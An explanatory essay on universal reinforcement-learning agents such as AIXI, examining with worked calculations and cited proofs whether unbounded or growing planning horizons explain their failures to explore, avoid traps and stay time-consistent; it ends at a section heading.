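# Unbounded horizons as an explanation of the failures of universal agents

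## What are universal agents, and what does the claim about horizons say?

A universal agent is an idealised learner whose hypotheses include every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal account of how to act with unlimited computation and no advance knowledge of the environment. Nobody can run AIXI, but it serves as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

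AIXI is meant to be an ideal agent, but it has a surprising number of known defects. It can stop exploring while something better remains undiscovered, and repairs that force it to keep exploring can lead it into situations it cannot leave. Some related agents make plans and then abandon them even though they have learned nothing new. These agents may fail because they look too far ahead, with planning horizons that are infinite or lengthen with age. Rival explanations are that no computer can run AIXI, or that its mathematics places it outside the world it acts on.

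### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards by trial and error. At every time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot in the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

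The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next percept for every history and next action. Leike assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards between 0 and 1.

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes more than this, typically that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to know and that the agent can recover from any mistake. The second assumption fits video games well, because a player who loses can start again, but it does not fit a robot that could drive off a cliff. Universal agents have to do without both assumptions. Their environments may depend on the entire past, may behave one way for ten thousand steps and then another, and may contain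 traps, which are parts of the environment that the agent cannot leave and where rewards are low.

The simplest trap in the literature involves a single decision. In one environment, action α leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever, and action β leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever. In a second environment, α leads to heaven and β leads to hell. The agent can't learn which environment it is in before its first action, and learning it afterwards doesn't help because the agent can no longer change its reward.

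### How AIXI chooses

AIXI is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every environment it considers possible, and updates those weights as percepts arrive. Following Solomonoff's theory of induction, the prior gives an environment ν a weight proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The class of environments is slightly wider than the computable ones, since it also includes some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The weighted average of all these environments is the mixture ξ, and AIXI acts as though ξ were the true environment.

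In Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, the agent has a lifespan of m steps, and its action at step k is

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k … e_m | history, a_k … a_m)

where e stands for a percept. It is easiest to read from the inside out. For every way the future could go, the formula adds up the rewards and multiplies by the probability that ξ assigns to it. It then works backwards from step m, averaging over percepts, which the agent does not control, and maximising over actions, which it does.

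This calculation can lead the agent to explore without a separate rule for exploration. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 at every step, and an untried one has a 0.1 probability of paying 1 at every step and otherwise always pays nothing. The agent can go back after one try. With n steps left, trying the new option changes expected reward by 0.05n − 0.45, so the agent gains by trying it when more than nine steps remain. A policy that maximises expected reward under the agent's own prior is Bayes-optimal, and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for Solomonoff's prior.

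The definition leaves two choices open. The first is the universal Turing machine, roughly the programming language, used to measure the length of programs, which affects the prior. Hutter thought this choice mattered little, but Leike later showed that a badly chosen machine can ruin the agent. The second is m, which Hutter called the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Ideally he would have set m to infinity, but he noted subtleties that rule out at least the naive way of taking that limit.

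### Why rewards need weights

An infinite sum of rewards may itself be infinite, which can make a good policy and a mediocre one equal in value. A best policy may also not exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, at step k, and then receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so an agent with a finite lifespan waits until its last step. If an agent with no last step follows the limit of those policies, it waits forever and earns nothing, which is why Hutter calls immortal agents lazy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example, with no discounting and unlimited time, in which the agent should take a particular action eventually but always does better by taking it one step later,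 so no policy is optimal.

Here infinity really is the culprit, and the cure is standard. A discount function assigns a weight γ_t ≥ 0 to the reward at each time step t, and the weights must have a finite sum. Together with bounded rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, this guarantees that an optimal policy exists in every environment. Write Γ_t for the sum of the weights from t on, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, given the history h before step t, is then

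V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2}·r_{t+2} + … | h]

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν. AIXI with discounting is the policy that maximises this value with the mixture ξ in the place of ν.

The factor 1/Γ_t does not affect which policy is best at a given moment, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same number. It matters when comparing values at different ages. If the weights are 0.9^t, the total weight remaining at step 100 is about 0.00027. Without the factor, the values of an agent in heaven and an agent in hell would differ by only that much, and the difference would keep shrinking, so any policy would look optimal in the long run. With the factor, heaven is worth 1 and hell 0 at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) say in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the factor's purpose is to keep values comparable in the limit.

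The weight γ_k is fixed for each step k and does not depend on when the agent plans. The relative weight of rewards at steps 1,000 and 1,001 is therefore the same whether the agent is planning at step 1 or step 500.

### The effective horizon

Even when the weights never reach zero, the distant future soon counts for very little. The effective horizon makes this precise. For a small number ε, it is the smallest number of steps k after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left:

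H_t(ε) = min{k : Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε}

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if two policies behave identically for the next H_t(ε) steps, their values differ by at most ε. An agent that plans only that far ahead therefore loses almost no value by its own estimate.

For geometric discounting, where γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1, the ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is γ^k, so the horizon does not depend on t. With γ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.052 after 28 steps and 0.047 after 29, so for ε = 0.05 the horizon is 29 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is 299 steps. For power discounting, where γ_t = t^(−β) with β above 1, the horizon grows with t. If β = 2, Γ_t is roughly 1/t and the ratio is roughly t/(t + k), which falls to 0.05 when k reaches 19t, so at step 100 the agent is planning as far ahead as about step 2,000.

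| Discounting | Weight γ_t | Effective horizon H_t(ε) | ε = 0.05, t = 100 | ε = 0.05, t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m (here 1,000) | 1/m up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up | 856 | 1 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | γ^t | ln ε / ln γ, rounded up | 29 | 29 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | γ^t | ln ε / ln γ, rounded up | 299 | 299 |
| Power, β = 2 | t^(−β) | about (ε^(−1/(β−1)) − 1)·t | about 1,900 | about 19,000 |
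| Subgeometric | e^(−√t)/√t | about 2√t·ln(1/ε) + (ln ε)² | about 69 | about 199 |

The rows follow a table in Leike's thesis, corrected to include a factor of 2 missing from its subgeometric row. The ratio of the remaining weights there is about e^(√t − √(t+k)), and solving for k gives the factor of 2. Subgeometric discounting is a useful middle case because its horizon grows without limit but shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age.

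The value of ε is a convention, and the length of the horizon depends heavily on it. Hutter's 2006 paper uses ε = 1/2, which gives an agent with γ = 0.95 a horizon of about 14 steps and an agent with quadratic weights a horizon exactly equal to its age. Hutter finds a horizon that grows with age appealing because the designer does not have to fix a time-scale in advance, and because people of age k seldom seem to plan for more than about the next k years. Weights that decay more slowly give longer horizons; with γ_k = 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows roughly as the square of the age.

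### What "infinite horizon" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

An unbounded horizon can mean an infinite lifetime. The lifetime is the number of steps after which no reward has any weight, and it is infinite when Γ_t stays above zero for every t. Every agent in the table except the first has an infinite lifetime.

An "unbounded horizon" can also mean an effective horizon that grows without limit, as it does under power and subgeometric discounting. Leike calls an effective horizon bounded if, for each ε, H_t(ε) always stays below some constant. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, so an agent with γ = 0.9 never looks much more than 29 steps ahead, even though it lives forever. Writers who blame "the infinite horizon" for such an agent's failure need to specify whether they mean an infinite lifetime or an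 unbounded effective horizon.

Lastly, the phrase can refer to the evaluation period, the stretch of time over which the agent is judged. Many theorems about universal agents concern the limit of infinite time. The main example is asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to eventually do as well as is still possible from its current situation. The evaluation period isn't part of the agent, so shortening it doesn't change the agent's actions. An infinite evaluation period can also make an agent look better than it is. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that has entered an inescapable hell counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

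A bounded horizon can also be very long. Hutter's 2000 paper suggests a value of 2^(2^16) for the end of the planning period, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The effective horizon of an agent with that lifetime shrinks by about one step with every step it takes. But at the start of its life, the agent looks further ahead than any geometric agent in the table, and further than the power-discounting agent will for an extremely long time. Any bound should cure a failure that comes from the horizon being infinite, but a bound this large will not cure one that comes from looking very far ahead.

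### The failures

An agent that must be sure of learning has to keep trying unfamiliar courses of action, because any of them might lead to something valuable. Some lead into traps, and the agent cannot always tell which before it tries them. Leike, who credits the wording to the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

Unmodified AIXI errs in the opposite direction, by exploring too little. Once it expects to lose more from another experiment than it would gain, it settles into a routine and never discovers later improvements in the environment outside that routine. Laurent Orseau, who proved this, called it the "good enough effect". *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with working demonstrations of small-scale universal agents, lists lack of exploration and poor performance under certain priors among AIXI's important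 flaws. The two are connected. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and that added exploration can alleviate the problem.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it plans an action for a later situation but prefers a different one when the situation comes, despite having learned nothing new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of the many people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. AIXI as defined above is time-consistent because the weight of each time step never changes. An agent with a moving horizon, which always plans the same number of steps ahead, can be time-inconsistent. Lengthening the planning period over time is not a safe remedy. According to a footnote in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal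 Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an agent that plans up to step k² when it is at step k can perform very poorly.

### The suspected causes

The most familiar complaint about AIXI is that it is incomputable, meaning that no program can output its actions. *From AGI to ASI* calls this "the big crux". In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the stronger result that no program can be relied on to settle on the right action, even if it can revise its answer any finite number of times. They also found that this stronger result does not apply to a version of AIXI that comes within ε of the best possible value, even with an infinite horizon. One might suspect that an agent defined by an impossible computation will have impossible properties, and that any agent one could actually build would not have them.

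Dualism is the assumption that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Leike considers it accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, whose hardware is part of the environment and subject to its laws. An agent is embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on. AIXI has no obvious way to represent itself as embedded, and critics illustrate the danger with an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

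These two suspected causes are hard to test separately. AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so, as Leike observes, its environment can never contain another AIXI. A shorter horizon does not remove problems of this sort. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines a universal agent, AIQI, that predicts its returns over a fixed number of steps H but still faces the "grain of truth" problem, the difficulty of including agents like itself among its hypotheses.

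Unbounded horizons are the remaining possible explanation, and it has some initial plausibility. When more of the future counts, a discovery is worth more, and so is a gamble to obtain it. Exploration also takes longer, because an agent may have to follow an unfamiliar course of action for an entire effective horizon to find out whether it is worthwhile. For the power-discounting agent in the table, that means nineteen times its age. Hutter raised a related worry in 2000. The mixture ξ is proven to predict the true environment well only when the agent's experience is much longer than the future period it is predicting. An agent whose horizon is a multiple of its age never meets that condition.

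### The claim and the test

The strongest form of the claim is that all these failures come from horizons that are infinite or grow without bound. It implies that bounding the horizon would remove each failure, even if the agent remained incomputable and outside its environment, and that the failures would remain if the agent were computable and embedded but still had an unbounded horizon.

This is a hypothesis for testing, and it would be wrong to attribute it to Hutter, Lattimore or Leike. The nearest support comes from Lattimore and Hutter's paper on asymptotic optimality, where they write that the existence of asymptotically optimal agents "depends critically on the effective horizon". That statement concerns only one kind of guarantee and doesn't cover traps or changes of plan. In 2000 Hutter had supposed, to the contrary, that a sufficiently large horizon, a sufficiently general prior,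 or both would remove most if not all problems of balancing exploration against exploitation.

The natural test is to change one suspected cause, hold the others fixed, and see whether the failure persists. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows how an experiment can isolate the effect of discounting. It uses AIμ, an agent that already knows its true environment, so changes in behaviour could not come from differences in what the agent had learned. For universal agents, the comparison mostly has to be theoretical, and it requires some care. For instance, giving an agent a finite lifetime also makes its effective horizon shrink as it ages, so if a failure then disappears, either change might be the reason.

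Two small cases from Leike's thesis show that the test can give either result. In the first, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Leike gives AIXI a "dogmatic" prior that makes it believe departing from a certain bad policy leads to hell. AIXI sticks to that policy and gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. With the same prior but a horizon of one step, AIXI ignores any punishment that begins after the next reward, so it learns to predict the sequence. Bounding the horizon at one step removes this failure, though the agent remains as incomputable and dualistic as before.

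The other case is the choice between heaven and hell. Over a lifetime of m steps, an agent that takes α loses all m available rewards in one of the two environments, and an agent that takes β loses them all in the other. Bounding the horizon limits the size of the loss, but the risk of choosing wrongly is the same for every m, even m = 1, because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

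## Does looking further ahead make an agent more willing to risk a trap?

In the choice between heaven and hell, a longer horizon did not change how much risk the agent would accept, because both outcomes begin immediately and last for the agent's whole life. In most decisions, the costs and benefits arrive at different times, so the horizon matters. Looking further ahead can then make an agent either more or less willing to risk a trap.

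Small calculations show both effects for Bayes-optimal agents, which try something new only when they expect it to increase their discounted reward. Most of the examples compare two agents with geometric discounting, a short-sighted one with γ = 0.9 and a far-sighted one with γ = 0.99, which looks about ten times as far ahead. The factor 1/Γ_t normalizes values so that a reward of r at every step has value r.

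### A risk that only the far-sighted agent takes

Suppose a known action pays 1/2 at every step. An untried action pays 0 for one step, and then one of three things happens. With probability q the agent gets a reward of 1 forever, with probability p it falls into a trap that pays 0 forever, and otherwise it goes back to the known action. The known action is worth 1/2, and the untried one is worth

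γ · [q · 1 + p · 0 + (1 − p − q) · 1/2] = (γ/2)(1 + q − p)

where the factor γ comes from the step without reward. The agent therefore tries the new action when γ(1 + q − p) is greater than 1, which is the same as

q − p > (1 − γ)/γ

The right-hand side is the loss from giving up one step, which is 0.111 for the short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9) and 0.0101 for the far-sighted one (γ = 0.99). Suppose q = 0.05 and p = 0.03, a difference of 0.02. The untried action is then worth 0.459 to the short-sighted agent, which declines it, and 0.5049 to the far-sighted agent, which accepts. Both agents have the same beliefs about the world, and only the longer horizon leads the second to accept a 3% risk of permanent ruin for an expected gain of about 0.005.

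The risk accumulates if such opportunities keep turning up and their outcomes are independent. The condition for trying them stays the same, so the far-sighted agent takes one after another until it reaches either the permanent reward or the trap. It ends in the trap with probability 0.03/0.08, or 37.5%.

An agent with a finite horizon can also take the gamble. With a fixed lifetime, no discounting and n steps left, it compares n/2 with (n − 1)(1 + q − p)/2. At the same odds, it accepts whenever it has at least 52 steps left, so limiting its lifetime prevents the gamble only if the limit is very short.

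A growing horizon can also lead an agent to accept a risk it earlier refused. Take the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which Lattimore and Hutter use because they are easy to calculate with. Here Γ_t = 1/t, so the current step holds a share 1/(t + 1) of the remaining weight, and losing a step matters less as the agent ages. If the agent had to choose between trying the action now and never trying it, trying it would be worthwhile only after step 50. Since it can wait until a lost step matters even less, it waits until about step 100 and then takes the 3% risk, having learned nothing in between. It planned to do this from the start, so the change isn't time-inconsistent.

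There is a limit to how much risk a longer horizon can make attractive. As γ approaches 1, the price of the lost step falls to zero, but q − p stays where it was. If the trap is at least as likely as the permanent reward, the agent declines however far ahead it looks. What the agent already has matters too. If the known action pays c instead of 1/2, the condition becomes

q(1 − c) − pc > c(1 − γ)/γ

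With c = 0.9, q must be more than nine times p even when γ is extremely close to 1, so no agent would accept the odds above. With c = 0.1, every agent with γ above about 0.70 would accept them, including the short-sighted one.

### A trap that only the short-sighted agent enters

Suppose a trap pays 1 for k steps and then 0 forever, a safe alternative pays 1/2 forever, and the agent knows all of this. Entering the trap is worth 1 − γ^k, so the agent enters when γ^k is below 1/2. At γ = 0.9, it enters when k is at least 7, because 0.9^7 is about 0.478. At γ = 0.99, it enters only when k is at least 69. For every k from 7 to 68, the short-sighted agent enters and the far-sighted one stays out.

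With k = 7, the short-sighted agent collects a total reward of 7 over 1,000 steps, when it could have collected 500. It has made no mistake by its own discounted standard, and the loss shows only in the undiscounted total. Leike draws the same conclusion about regret, which is how much less undiscounted reward an agent collects than it would have by following the best policy from the start. Even a policy that is optimal for a fully known environment can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because discounting makes the agent short-sighted and the environment may not allow it to recover.

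A horizon of one step is the extreme case. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) write that "no threat of hell can deter" an agent with this horizon. AIXI therefore no longer obeys because of a false belief that disobedience leads to hell, but it would also enter a real hell for a slightly higher reward on the way in.

A longer horizon has opposite effects in the two examples because the rewards arrive in a different order. It gives less weight to early rewards and more to late ones. In the 3% gamble, the drawback comes first and the favourable odds come later, so a longer horizon makes the agent more willing to take the risk. The trap that gives rewards at first does its harm late, so a longer horizon deters the agent from entering it.

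| Agent | Takes the gamble with q = 0.05 and p = 0.03? | Enters the trap that pays 1 for k steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | No | If k is at least 7 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | Yes | If k is at least 69 |
| Fixed lifetime, n steps left | If n is at least 52 | If k > n/2 |
| Weights 1/(t(t + 1)), at step t | Yes, after waiting until about step 100 | If k > t |

The last row shows one agent becoming more cautious about one trap and more willing to gamble as it ages. By step 1,000, its horizon is long enough that it refuses a trap that would give the full reward for the next 900 steps, and also takes the 3% gamble.

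The horizon also affects which mistakes are as bad as a trap, which is worth 0 at every horizon. If a pit pays 0 for 50 steps before the agent can return to its reward of 1/2, falling in leaves the short-sighted agent with a value of about 0.003, hardly better than a trap, while the far-sighted agent still has about 0.30. Leike observes that recovery becomes easier as the effective horizon grows, because the agent has more time to carry it out. A far-sighted agent will therefore, with good reason, accept some risks of falling into pits that a short-sighted agent should avoid almost as carefully as traps.

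### What it is worth to find out

When there are no traps, a longer horizon makes information more valuable. Leike describes a set of slot machines in which one familiar arm pays 1 − ε on every pull. Of the n other arms, one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. Over n steps, an agent that stays with the familiar arm loses εn compared with always pulling the best arm, while an agent that searches for the best arm loses about n/2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, these losses are 1 and about 50, so the Bayes-optimal agent does not search.

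A longer life favors searching, because a full search takes 49.5 failed pulls on average however long the agent lives, while the loss from staying grows by 0.01 with every step. The agent should therefore search if it has more than 4,950 steps left, and otherwise keep pulling its current arm even though a slightly better one exists.

Under-exploration, AIXI's other well-known defect, comes partly from a horizon that is too short, but AIXI can stop exploring however long its horizon is.

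### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do as well as possible, on average, in every computable environment. Orseau's 2010 proof of the "good enough effect" showed that it does not. No Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal if its hypotheses include all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. They add that AIXI stops exploring in some environments and after some histories.

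Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and then returns it to where it started. If the agent enters at step t, the corridor is H_t(1/t) steps long, so only a fraction 1/t of the remaining discount weight lies beyond its end.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the consequences of the policy it follows, so its estimate of that value must also shrink towards zero. However, the environment is computable, so the prior gives it some positive weight w, and that weight never drops below w because the environment is deterministic and matches every observation. The agent knows that it could exploit instead, which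 is worth 1/2 in this environment, so its estimate of the best policy's value must be at least w/2. This contradicts the shrinking estimate, so the agent must stop exploring after some step t₀.

The proof then introduces an environment that is identical up to t₀ but changes afterwards, so that the best policy earns 1 at every step. Because the agent never explores again, it doesn't detect the change and keeps earning 1/2. Its value is exactly 1/2 below the best possible at every later step.

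The first environment contains no traps, and the agent stops exploring only because exploring takes time. The horizon affects only the length of the corridor. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the corridor is 44 steps long at step 100 and 88 steps long at step 10,000. For the agent with weights 1/(t(t + 1)), it is already 9,900 steps long at step 100. A more patient agent will walk down longer corridors, but some computable environment has corridors that are too long for it. The argument requires only a computable discount function whose remaining weight is always positive, so the failure occurs with bounded effective horizons as well as growing ones.

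### A test that stops being worthwhile

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a smaller example, in which an agent decides to stop. The agent has γ = 0.9 and two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, which has prior probability 1/2, or gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i on. The prior probability of each i is 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), so action 1 has a 1/4 chance of giving 1 from step 0 and a 1/12 chance of starting to give 1 at step 1.

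Testing action 1 at step 0 has a 1/4 chance of revealing a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step and returns to action 0. The test is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

which is more than the 0.5 it would get without exploring, so the agent must explore early in its life.

Now suppose that it tests action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting date up to step 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. To find out whether another test could be worthwhile, Cohen and colleagues make a generous assumption about the remaining 1/103, namely that the agent would receive a reward of 1 at every step from the new test onwards. Even then, testing is worth at most

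(102/103) · (0.5 · 0.9) + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. If action 1 begins to give reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life.

The outcome depends on γ. Replacing 0.9 by γ in the bound gives

(102/103) · (γ/2) + 1/103 < 1/2

which holds only while γ is below 101/102, or about 0.9902. The agent with γ = 0.99 just falls short of this threshold and gives up too. Above it, the bound no longer rules out exploration, and further tests do become worthwhile. With γ = 0.999, a single new test is better than giving up from step 112 on, provided the agent hasn't tested again in the meantime.

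The same calculation works for a failed test at any step N, after which the probability that action 1 will ever yield a reward is 1/(N + 3). The bound rules out all further tests once N reaches 1/(1 − γ) − 2. That is step 8 for γ = 0.9, step 98 for γ = 0.99 and step 998 for γ = 0.999. Multiplying the horizon by ten lets the agent keep exploring about ten times as long, but it eventually stops for any fixed γ below 1.

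An agent whose effective horizon grows without limit does better here. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), after a failed test at step N, a new test becomes preferable to giving up once the step number exceeds 2N + 3. After a failure at step 100, this happens at step 204. The same reasoning applies after each later failure, so the agent never stops testing for good, and it will discover the better action whenever that action begins to give reward. In this example, a bounded horizon causes the failure that an unbounded one prevents. The growing horizon helps because a test always takes a single step. In Leike's corridor, a test takes longer as the horizon grows, which cancels the advantage.

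It is debatable whether the agent is wrong to stop exploring. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau accepts that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal in a certain sense, but considers it "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues prove that agents guaranteed to learn every computable environment typically end up destroyed or incapacitated, and they regard AIXI's decision to stop as reasonable in comparison. AIXI maximises expected reward by its own beliefs, but it fails by the standard of asymptotic optimality, which ignores the losses from exploration along the way.

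### Too little time to explore

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. In their view, a discounting Bayesian agent such as AIXI doesn't have time to explore enough, because it has to start exploiting as soon as possible. It knows little at the beginning and depends heavily on its prior, so if it explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases.

This is close to the opposite of the claim that unbounded horizons are to blame. If the agent has too little time, bounding its horizon should make matters worse, and it does in one important class of environments, ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In these, the current state contains all the relevant information about the past, and the agent can always get back to any state. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are all of this kind becomes optimal in the limit if its effective horizon grows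 without bound. Leike explains that exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, the share of it spent on those steps shrinks toward zero, so the agent loses little by starting to explore from scratch at any age. With a bounded effective horizon the guarantee fails, because a bad prior can lock the agent into a poor routine.

The diagnosis still doesn't cover every case. Orseau's theorem applies to agents with growing horizons, so a longer horizon is not always enough. Where there are traps, a longer horizon can also make exploration more dangerous, as it did for the agent that accepted a 3% risk of ruin. How much a Bayesian agent favors exploration or caution depends largely on its prior. For example, if we swap the values of q and p in the 3% gamble, the agent declines at every horizon. A reply in an online discussion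 of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen and colleagues, makes the same point about priors. It adds that there is a fundamental trade-off between learning and staying safe, and that Bayes-optimality does not guarantee the right balance.

Leike and Hutter warn that one agent given added exploration as a remedy has to take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

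## Which learning guarantees disappear when the horizon grows?

AIXI gives up on exploration, but a designer can force an agent to keep exploring. Whether that agent then learns to act well depends on how much reward it loses by exploring, and this loss grows with the horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, no deterministic agent can meet even a fairly weak standard of learning. This result is the best formal evidence that unbounded horizons explain the failures of universal agents, but it covers fewer horizons and fewer agents than that claim does.

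### Strong and weak guarantees

Suppose that policy π is acting in an environment μ and that h is the history before step t. Write V*(μ, h) for the value of the best policy from that point on. The gap

Δ_t = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

is the value that the agent gives up by following π. Lattimore and Hutter call π strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every μ in the class,

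Δ_t → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)/n → 0 as n → ∞

If the agent or the environment behaves randomly, the limit must hold with probability 1.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates strong from weak optimality. One slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the agent plays the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But each bad play adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and there are only ten bad plays in the first 1,000 steps. The average gap is about 0.01 by then and keeps falling toward zero, so the agent is weakly optimal, which allows mistakes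 to continue forever as long as they become rare enough.

### A test that takes as long as the agent's life so far

Lattimore and Hutter's main negative result uses the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), for which half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond about step 2t. They prove that with these weights no deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

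The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 1/4, so the best policy is to play up forever. An agent that doesn't know this may want to check whether down becomes valuable after long enough. Suppose it checks by playing down at every step from t to 2t. Until step 1.5t, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls within the rest of the block, so the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best possible. Those steps make up a quarter of its life up to step 2t, so its average gap at that point is at least 1/64. (The exact figure is about 1/16, because the agent's value is already lower before the block begins.)

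The loss is the same whether the block runs from step 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. If the agent explores like this infinitely often, its average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64, so it cannot converge to zero. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop completing such blocks after some step T.

The second environment is identical until step T. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 1/4, but if the agent ever plays down at every step from some t′ to 2t′, down gives 1 from then on. The agent never does this, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and never finds out which one it is in. Its value stays at or below 1/2. Playing down forever would have a value of 5/8, because it gives 1/4 over half of the remaining weight and 1 over the other half. The gap is at least 1/8 at every later step, so the average gap does not vanish either.

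The agent fails because a single test takes as long as the agent has already been running. Neither environment contains a trap, and the argument does not depend on the agent's computing power.

### Why a constant horizon helps

With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for the same class of environments. The agent has two actions and a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it acts optimally for the first environment on the list that is consistent with its history. At step t it also begins a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. The burst lasts log t steps, during which the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin.

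The agent's model eventually stops changing, because a refuted environment never becomes consistent again and the agent never has to look past the true environment on its list. Suppose the final model is wrong in a way that causes a lasting average gap between the agent's policy and the best policy for the true environment. Then at a substantial share of steps, the best policy would do noticeably better. The difference must appear within the effective horizon, since later rewards hardly count. If the agent followed the best policy for one effective horizon from such a step, it would therefore observe something that contradicts its model.

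With probability 1, infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the effective horizon is 29 steps at every age, and bursts are at least that long from about step 4 trillion on. In each of these bursts, 29 coin tosses match the best policy with probability 2^(−29), or about 1 in 537 million. This probability never shrinks, so the tosses eventually match the best policy in one of the bursts and refute the model, which contradicts the assumption that the model was final.

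The agent also spends little time on the bursts. The expected total up to step n is about (ln n)²/2 steps, or about 95 in the first million. However, the guarantee applies only in the limit. The agent has begun about ln n bursts by step n, so if it needs 537 million, it can expect to wait until a step whose number has more than 200 million digits.

A constant horizon also makes the standard easier to meet, without helping the agent find hidden rewards. In the environment with the hidden reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 at step 1,000 would need about 1,000 steps to unlock it, and rewards that far away have almost no weight. Playing down is worth about 1/4 to this agent and playing up is worth 1/2, so an agent that never unlocks the reward has a gap of zero, even though it earns only half of what it could over a long life.

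### How fast the horizon may grow

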